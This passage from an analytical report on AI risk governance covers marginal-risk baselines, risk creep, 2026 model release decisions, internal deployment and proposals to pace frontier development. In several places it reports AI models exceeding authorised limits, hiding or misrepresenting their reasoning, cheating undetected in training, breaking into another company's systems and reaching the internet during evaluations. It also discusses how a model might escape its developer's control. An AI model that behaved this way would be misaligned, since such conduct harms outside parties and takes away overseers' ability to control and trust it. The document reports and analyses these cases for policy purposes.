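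Two models can also be more useful together than either is alone. For example, one model might succeed at the first part of a two-part attack 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, while another model has the opposite strengths. Each completes the whole attack 9% of the time, but an attacker who uses the better model for each part succeeds 81% of the time. Williams and colleagues think attackers would probably gain something from combining models, so a company can't rule out added risk just by showing that its model is no better overall than a rival's.

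For accidents, the number of users matters more than the choices of attackers. If a rival's model has 10 million users and gives unsafe medical advice, and a company with 50 million different users relaxes its own model to the same level, the number of people at risk rises from 10 million to 60 million. The company's users are in no less danger because the rival's model was already unsafe.

Loss of control raises a similar problem. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, so the second model adds almost as much risk as it would if the first did not exist. Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped models might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour. Nobody has good evidence about how likely that is, and the 1.99% figure does not assume it.

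### Small increases and a large total

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They find that developers do not consistently say which they use. Measured against the second baseline, each new model can appear to add little risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

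Suppose every release adds 10% to the risk left by the one before. After *n* releases, the risk is

*R*₀ × 1.1ⁿ,

where *R*₀ is the risk at the start. After eight releases, it has more than doubled. After twelve, it is about 3.1 times its original level, although every developer reported an increase of only 10%. Six companies that each released two models a year would get there in one year.

A company can also pass a marginal test by taking smaller steps. If the limit is 10% per release, a model that raises the risk by 30% fails, but three successive models that each raise it by 9.2% all pass and together raise it by about 30%. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to release small updates, so this can happen without any intent to evade the rule. Anthropic's limit on how far a new model may differ from the last has the same weakness when a company makes several allowed jumps in a row.

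Smaller steps between releases have an advantage because problems may appear while they are still minor. But a small change from the previous system doesn't show that the new one is safe. A safety margin also doesn't help much if the threshold for unacceptable risk rises with each release.

Limiting the increase in risk per year instead of per release would remove the incentive to split a large increase across several releases. It would not limit the combined increase from several companies. If one company adds 1% to the total risk each month, the total rises by about 13% in a year, but if ten companies each do so, it is multiplied by 3.3.

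The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of accumulation "risk creep" and adds that one irresponsible company could raise the baseline for everybody by releasing a dangerous model. The Forum is an industry body, and it accepts this criticism even though its members benefit from flexible baselines. Neither the Forum nor Alaga and Chen establish how quickly the total risk is rising. The 10% figure is an illustration, and a release that mainly helps defenders could lower the total.

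### Three developers and one catastrophe

Marginal risk can be small even when the total is extreme. Suppose several developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to do so decides the outcome. There is a 10% chance that its system is well enough aligned to avoid a catastrophe and to stop later systems from causing one. With *n* developers, the probability of catastrophe is

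0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

| Developers | Chance that anyone builds such an AI | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Each of the three developers can truthfully say that dropping out alone would reduce the risk by only 2.88 points. The three reductions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk. The rest doesn't appear in any developer's marginal analysis, because any one of them could cause the catastrophe without the others.

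The same problem arises in law. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without working there. Some courts would still hold all the operators liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death they all helped to cause.

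When risks are small and independent, though, marginal analysis gives careless developers a much weaker excuse. A virus laboratory with poor security might have a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11% a year. If a second laboratory is equally careless, together they have about a 21% chance of starting at least one pandemic in a year, so each still adds about 10 percentage points. "Others are doing it too" is therefore a bad excuse even on the marginal test. It becomes more persuasive only when the others have already made the harm likely, or when the developers' systems would fail in the same circumstances.

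The three-developer example also shows why an agreement could work. Suppose each developer would accept up to 10 points of added risk for the benefits of its own system. If nobody else is building one, starting would add 72 points, so no developer would want to. If two others are building, joining adds only 2.88 points, so the third would go ahead. Each developer is therefore content to do whatever the other two are doing. If they all apply a marginal test that takes their rivals' behaviour as given, they will stay in whichever situation they are already in. To move from all building to the safer situation where none are, each needs to be able to check that the others have stopped.

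Many developers who consider AI dangerous say their involvement improves the odds, because they are more careful than whoever would take their place. This is a stronger claim than that they add little risk. In the same example, if the third developer has a 50% chance of aligning its system instead of 10%, and is as likely as the others to finish first, its entry lowers the probability of catastrophe from 86.4% to about 76%. Its chance of success needs to exceed only about 19% for its entry to help.

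So the bolder claim can be correct even when the total risk is taken into account. But like the case for keeping a careful developer in the lead, it fails if the other developers speed up too much in response. A probability of 76% would also still be intolerable to almost anyone. Improving the odds in this way gives a company a good reason to join the race, but doesn't show that there should be a race.

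### Open-weight models and the rising baseline

Open-weight releases raise the rival-based baseline permanently and are, as Tse and colleagues put it, one-directional. If a rival's closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can lower the baseline again by adding a filter or withdrawing the model.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones determines how soon this happens. If the lag is *m* months and capability doubles every *d* months, the leading closed model is ahead by a factor of

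2^(*m*/*d*).

With the four-month doubling time used earlier, the closed model is twice as capable as the best open one if the lag is four months, four times as capable if it is eight months, and eight times as capable if it is a year.

These lags are examples, but any constant lag has the same consequence. A company that compares each new model with the best open model will find the same gap every time. After two years, both models are 64 times as capable as at the start, but the measured gap is unchanged. If the company considered a fourfold lead acceptable the first time, later models will also pass its test, however dangerous they have become. If open models catch up a little, the test becomes easier to pass.

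A constant lag also limits how long a closed model's safeguards can keep a capability from attackers. If the lag is eight months, a filter can delay attackers by at most eight months, but it can still be worth having if defenders use that time.

Analysts can also easily overstate what attackers can do with an open model. Tse and colleagues point out that running and modifying the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise. A criminal who lacks these may be unable to use the best open model but able to use a closed one through a website. The relevant baseline for that criminal is a smaller open model, so a company that drops the filter on its closed model adds more risk than a comparison of test scores with the best open model would suggest.

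The opposite mistake is to compare only the versions that developers publish. A skilled team can remove an open model's safeguards and share the altered copy with people who could not have done it themselves. According to Tse and colleagues, the gap in dangerous ability between the protected and stripped versions grows with model size. A fair baseline therefore includes altered copies of existing open models, and a developer releasing new weights has to assess its own model with its safeguards removed too. Tse and colleagues add that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

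### Fixed baselines and limits on the total

The most direct remedy is to hold the baseline constant. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model's risk before safeguards. Anthropic's current policy still includes a 2023 baseline as an example in one threshold for chemical and biological weapons. That threshold depends on whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit in, for instance, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

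A fixed baseline would have revealed the threefold rise in the earlier example. The Forum objects that such a baseline could hold back a careful company while others carry on with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to keep to it without shared standards. It also notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, terrorist groups may become more or less active, and defences may improve. Such changes are reasons to update the estimate of risk from time to time, but not to add every new model to the baseline used to judge the next.

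Companies could keep comparing new models with recent ones and combine the results. If they report how much each release changes the risk relative to the one before, anyone can multiply the figures to get the rise since a fixed date, without knowing the absolute risk at the start. The result would be rough. If the true increase per release is somewhere between 5% and 15%, twelve releases multiply the risk by anything from 1.8 to 5.4. That range is still far more informative than twelve separate statements that the increase was small. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release.

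Alaga and Chen ask for less. They want developers to say which kind of baseline they are using, to be more open about the factors that affect risk, and to prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A company could state its kind of baseline immediately and with almost no effort. This would at least prevent two companies from both reporting "low marginal risk" when one is comparing with 2023 and the other with last month.

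Other industries also use marginal comparisons, but differently. Ziosi and colleagues mention a European transport principle that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. A new train usually replaces an old one, so if both are equally safe, the total risk stays about the same. But a new AI model usually joins those already in use, so the total risk rises even if the new model is as safe as the others. The transport principle also doesn't justify a company weakening an existing safeguard because a competitor has a worse one. Williams and colleagues doubt that any aviation regulator would accept such an argument from an airline.

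A limit on total risk would deal with accumulation directly. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, and manufacturers have to meet it whatever their competitors do. For AI, a regulator might decide that all developers together may create at most a 1% chance of a certain catastrophe in a year. Ten developers with equal shares could each create about 0.1%, and a newcomer would need some of the others' share. A company could no longer argue that the risk it added was harmless because the total was already high, since a high total would leave it less room under the limit.

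No regulator can yet measure AI risk well enough to divide it this precisely. Ziosi and colleagues note that company frameworks often don't explain how to combine the different risks from a single model, let alone from all models. Some developers would also be outside the regulator's reach. If a foreign open-weight model used up the whole 1%, the regulator would have to forbid every domestic release or raise the limit. Domestic companies would argue that forbidding their models could not bring the risk back down.

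The Frontier Model Forum suggests a more modest arrangement in which developers commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to check. This would make it harder for a company to lower its safeguards because it mistakenly believed its rivals had. But if one influential company refused to join, its weaker safeguards could become part of the standard that everyone else promised to match.

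## Release decisions in 2026 and models kept for internal use

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted or withheld several of their strongest models. The reported reasons either concerned the model in question or had nothing to do with danger. A company that reasoned from all five premises would have cited the danger from the next model.

| Model | Decision | Reported reason | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
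| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Access for selected partners only | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | This model |
| Model 2 (August) | No plans to release | An exploratory version that Anthropic never meant to release | None stated |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Staged release with restricted cyber abilities | Critical level of skill at cyberattacks | This model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Planned release shelved | Poor results in safety tests | This model |

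### What the companies decided

In April, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. During testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use that skill to repair software, but attackers could use it too. Anthropic was much less worried about new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. It thought the risk of catastrophe from them would stay low even if everyone could use the model, though it was substantially uncertain.

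Anthropic added in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", probably because the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic deserves credit for doing more than its policy required. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, or used the policy to hold the company to account if it had chosen differently.

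Anthropic wanted to learn from Mythos Preview while developing its next models for general use and the safeguards they would need. This is the hopeful version of premise 5, in which a limited release makes later models safer. Anthropic also warned that its alignment methods could easily be inadequate for significantly more advanced systems, but did not give this as a reason for restricting Mythos Preview.

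Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 is weaker evidence of caution than it first appears. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, including Model 2. It was not slowing development broadly, and its staff were using the model heavily.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cyber abilities, which it later rated Critical. In September, it first gave access to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. As with Mythos Preview, the concern was what people could do with this particular model, but OpenAI had a written threshold for the danger.

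Later in September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release Astra's successor because the model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Part of the problem was that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to holding back a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

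This case supports premise 3, because a newer model behaved worse than people would have expected from a good record for the previous one. It also gives the gradual view some support, because OpenAI found the fault before release. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not remove the problem's cause. According to a headline in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 18 November on OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. That was about seven weeks after news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. The listing does not show whether OpenAI fixed the cause or only improved the test results.

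### When the successor is already in use

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced that it would not release the model to the public. Because Anthropic was worried about damage to its own systems, it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before allowing widespread internal use, the first time it had done such a review. The model passed, but after using it internally, Anthropic found problems in its own safety processes.

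Keeping a model internal mainly prevents misuse by customers. Even then, the model can act against instructions on the company's own systems, thieves can steal it, and staff can use it to build something more capable. Suppose a model would carry a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe if released, with 0.7 percentage points from customers' misuse, 0.2 from the model's own actions inside the company and 0.1 from theft. Keeping it internal cuts the risk to 0.3%. If customers' misuse accounts for only 0.2 points and the model's own actions for 0.7, the risk falls only to 0.8%.

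The agents a company uses internally can be especially dangerous because of their access. Suppose customers give a model 100 million tasks a month, with access that would let a bad action do 1% of the potential damage. Staff give it one million tasks, with access that would let a bad action do 50%. If the model misbehaves equally often on each task, internal use accounts for a third of the expected harm, although staff set only about 1% of the tasks. The harm expected from internal use remains even if the company doesn't release the model.

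OpenAI disclosed that the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face included an unreleased research system more capable than the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol (Fortune, 2026). A ban on releasing that system would not have prevented its part in the attack.

Internal use before release also gives a developer less time to prepare for a successor. If a company plans to release a model in 12 months but its staff will start using it in eight, safeguards against the model's own actions have to be ready in eight. Once staff are using the successor, holding back the present system can no longer delay the danger from the successor's actions, though it may still delay later models. The most important decisions for this kind of risk are then whether to train the successor and whether to use it internally.

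In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic renamed the section on catastrophic risk, previously called "Release decision process", partly because the assessment also informs decisions about whether to continue training.

### The Axios report

By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest internal models could ever be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios. The report cites more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates. They said that models far more powerful than those on sale had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or misrepresented it.

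Some sources thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. They also disagreed about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

None of the sources is named, so readers can't check how close each one was to the tests or how widely others shared their views. The two dozen people who agreed to speak to a reporter may also be more worried than their colleagues. But Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. The report is therefore good evidence of a serious disagreement inside the companies, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are.

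OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. It also said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's reply addresses the problem more directly, because a company can release models more slowly while using them internally as fast as before, but saying that it "may" slow down commits Anthropic to very little.

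Some people favor keeping the strongest models inside the companies and giving outsiders access through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. That could reduce misuse, but it would give a few companies sole control of the most capable systems. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was already worried that power was passing from governments to a few companies and individuals. On 23 November he asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risk, Business Standard reported. Outsiders would also lose the chance to find faults through ordinary use, which had helped METR assess Opus 4.6.

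### Amodei's proposals on pace

The public dispute had begun to move from release to training in July, when employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for tools to "pace" development. They were especially concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they wanted companies to have the option of slowing down later, rather than a pause. OpenAI also accepted that the world might need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future", in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

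By September, Amodei thought the time had come to pace frontier development. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research before models reached critical levels of capability, but he did not want to halt training or technical progress.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

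1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like that of employees. They check training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

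Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Mowshowitz writes that neither company has fully delivered, because both have let evaluators in without showing them everything an employee could see, partly to protect intellectual property. This matters for the second step because companies will be reluctant to slow down unless they can check that their rivals are slowing down too.

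The September essay called for limits on the pace of progress without giving a figure. On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally. The government could block internal training and use, as well as commercial releases, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei also proposed a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable.

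A simple model shows what a waiting period would do. Let *w* be its length and *m* the factor by which the new model speeds up research compared with the old one. During the wait, research continues at the old speed. If the next model would take longer than *w* to build at that speed, the wait delays it by

*w* × (1 − 1/*m*).

If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 60-day wait delays its successor by 10 days. If it makes research twice as fast, the delay is 30 days. The rule therefore causes little delay while AI contributes little to research, and more as the feedback loop gets stronger. This suits the danger much better than a fixed delay before public release. The rule's main weakness is the word "significantly", which allows the same small steps that get around a limit on marginal risk.

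Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates rely on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait. If it kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for white-collar work.

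Lifland welcomes the waiting period but doubts a year or two will be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks it will take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. Amodei hopes the right choices can make the risks very small. The two disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, so a better estimate of the delay from a waiting period would not settle their disagreement.

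### Pachocki's common limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also called for restraint in early September, in *An Alien Mind*. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026), he thought companies might need to slow development when they could no longer confidently show that their systems were safe. On 22 November, his *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) suggested a way to measure where such a slowdown should begin.

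Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it did not see during training. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

OpenAI measures the score on part of its own code, and a lower score means better predictions. The table gives scores and abilities from the summary in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The third column converts each score into the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gives to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

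| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and not to exceed it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The limit would apply to development, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a model internal. He thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research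 will speed up as much.

A perplexity limit does not depend on predicting which dangerous ability will appear next. OpenAI says it doesn't know what models in the next window will be able to do and may not be testing for it. A capability threshold can't protect against a danger nobody has thought of, but a perplexity limit would stop developers before they reached it. Unlike a fixed limit on computation, a perplexity limit also accounts for better training methods.

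Perplexity misses much of what makes models more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the progress between them came from further training and from teaching models to reason. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, which is a strong reason to include other measures in any limit.

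Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with a loss of 0.2 per character. If one company's tokens average four characters and the other's average five, the models' losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but companies would still need shared test data that none of them had trained on.

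The lowest possible score is also unknown, which makes a margin hard to set. If no model can get below 0.6, moving from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable error. If the floor is 0.3, the same move removes only about 17%. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports Pachocki's warning that small improvements near the floor will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

The proposal has the same if-then structure as company safety frameworks, but Pachocki has not specified the condition or the response. He named no first limit or date, as PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not say how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report summarised in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Sam Altman backed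 the idea, but the first reports did not mention any rival agreeing to it. OpenAI's graph showed an internal model scoring better than GPT-6.2, so the company already had a model ahead of its public ones when it proposed the limit.

### Those who oppose slowing down

President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto, in the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, replies that China is so far behind that Western companies would keep their lead even if they progressed more slowly. That is a reasonable defense of a short slowdown but a much weaker one of Lifland's proposal, since few leads would last if one side waited many years.

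The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei calls for cooperation but also supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as The Indian Express explained in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. China has less reason to accept a common pace if the agreement also keeps it behind. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents, but sharing information about accidents is a much smaller concession for either country than limiting its progress.

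Another argument for speed is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. Pachocki considers this the strongest case for quickly training much smarter models, in a passage from September quoted by Willison (2026). Such models could protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act. But he does not think this justifies recklessness. The limited release of Mythos Preview is a partial answer, since it gave defenders a strong model without giving it to everyone, but that model can't help them against a threat that only a still more capable one could stop.

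Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that slowing development "isn't the point" and that governments should set enforceable boundaries instead. In practice, the two approaches may differ little, because a rule against training a model before its safeguards are ready will also slow its developer down. Baronchelli would slow deployment while continuing the research needed to understand the risks. This position is easier to defend if "deployment" includes internal use. Otherwise, a company could keep a dangerous model off the market and still use thousands of copies of it to develop the next one.

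## Critics of the focus on successors

People who disagree about the pace of AI mostly accept that future models could be very dangerous. Other critics reject the focus on successors. They say that it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, that the danger is too speculative to guide decisions, or that people who warn about AI always say the next model will be the dangerous one.

### Harm that AI already does

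The 2023 pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that criticised large language models. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors on the paper objected to the letter in a statement published by DAIR (2023), a research institute Gebru founded. They wrote that the letter did nothing about harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic media was spreading, and power was passing to a few people. Mitchell said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

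Besides their concern about attention, critics argue that talk of "powerful digital minds" assigns responsibility to machines, which can't be held accountable, instead of to the companies that build them. They want laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products produce. They also reject the idea that society's only choice is how fast to move towards ever larger models.

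This objection can hold even if successors are dangerous, because a legislature that spends a month on hypothetical systems can't spend that month on workers' rights or faked images. But whether concern about one kind of harm reduces concern about the other is a factual question, and researchers have tested part of it.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times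 so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Stories about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same stories' effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

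| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
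| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the stories had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

Of the seven estimates, only the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact in the second study points towards distraction. The larger third study did not reproduce that fall. The third study's estimate and unadjusted p-value imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall that large. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

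The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming stories don't make people care less about present harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim is simply untrue. The experiments measured opinions after a single reading, not after years of coverage. People can also rate every risk highly, but a government has to divide a fixed budget among them.

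Policymakers' attention is harder to study, and the available examples are mixed. A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports that policymakers had already moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, after two years of greater interest. If existential risk did crowd out other subjects, it did not do so for long.

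Extinction may not be a very effective campaign subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about it have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. Someone worried mainly about successors may therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

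The two concerns conflict more clearly over remedies. Disclosure rules and legal liability could help with both present and future systems. But keeping the strongest models inside a few companies to prevent misuse would increase the concentration of power that "Stochastic Parrots" criticizes. Someone who holds both concerns would have to choose between them on this remedy, even if there were enough attention for both.

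### Slow diffusion and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the forecast behind the concern about successors. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI's effects depend less on what models can do than on how quickly people put them to use. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

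Critics expect slow adoption to protect people from a badly designed successor. They argue that an organisation will want to see a system work reliably on minor tasks before letting it make important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them, for example, its owners would stop using it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

AI companies don't always work this way. In 2026, Anthropic's models reached the open internet during evaluations in which nobody meant them to have access, so they did not have to earn it first. Also, under premise 3, a record of good behaviour on minor tasks may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception by models an engineering problem and point out that AI can help detect it. They may be right, but their solution works only if detection improves at least as fast as deception.

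In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow diffusion does not hold back attackers. They were replying to Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) accepted their view of the economy but not their view of safety. They rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to deal with misuse. For example, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and pay experts to find flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids.

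Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws faster than any human. Defenders used the tools too, and had better access to their own systems, so there was no need to keep the tools from the public. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society could recover from those attacks, but a brief period in which attackers had the advantage would be much worse if they could start a pandemic.

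Critics also argue that withholding models gains little, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. This is a strong reason to start building resilience now, but a weaker reason to release every model immediately, because defenders who need 20 weeks to repair their software would benefit greatly from a few months' delay.

Their view of successors has changed somewhat. In 2025, they said that their argument for slow effects would hold even if AI research sped up without limit. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan described the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself recursively. He still thinks no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work.

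In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). It will measure progress towards such self-improvement, among other things. They think models are advancing much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which is a better way to settle the disagreement than arguing about analogies with electricity.

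### How speculative the danger is

In July 2025, Brookings advised policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on problems more urgent than existential risk, though it accepted that AI companies must eventually deal with that risk. It argued that progress had slowed and that general intelligence was far off, citing a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce it. It also said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

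Later developments weakened the claim about research agents. By April 2026, Claude agents had beaten two human researchers on a well-defined safety problem, and by August Anthropic rated Claude as leading about a quarter of its AI research and development. Neither fact shows that superintelligence is near, and the survey concerned a harder question. But the advice to wait depended on having plenty of time, and one of the main reasons for expecting plenty of time held up for about a year. Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor and says that this did not influence the article.

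Two longtime critics of environmental alarm argued in the Breakthrough Journal in November 2026 that people have read too much into incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Training had rewarded the agents for cheating that nobody caught. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. The two writers compare such episodes to test flights, which push an aircraft until something fails. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards, and worry more about people misusing AI.

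Their explanation of the attack is plausible, but it doesn't make the attack less relevant to successors. If training can reward undetected cheating in one model, it can do the same in a more capable one. The agents also broke into another company's systems, so the attack was closer to a test failure that harms outsiders than to one that is safely contained.

The essay also calls misalignment incoherent, because people apply the term both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores an instruction not to hack. These uses are consistent if misalignment means departing from the developer's intentions, since a developer can want its model to refuse the first instruction and obey the second.

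The critics have a stronger case when they say that extinction is the wrong standard. They discuss a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people could die. A successor that contributed to such a war would be extremely dangerous without threatening the species, so the argument about successors doesn't depend on a risk of extinction.

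### Deciding before the evidence is in

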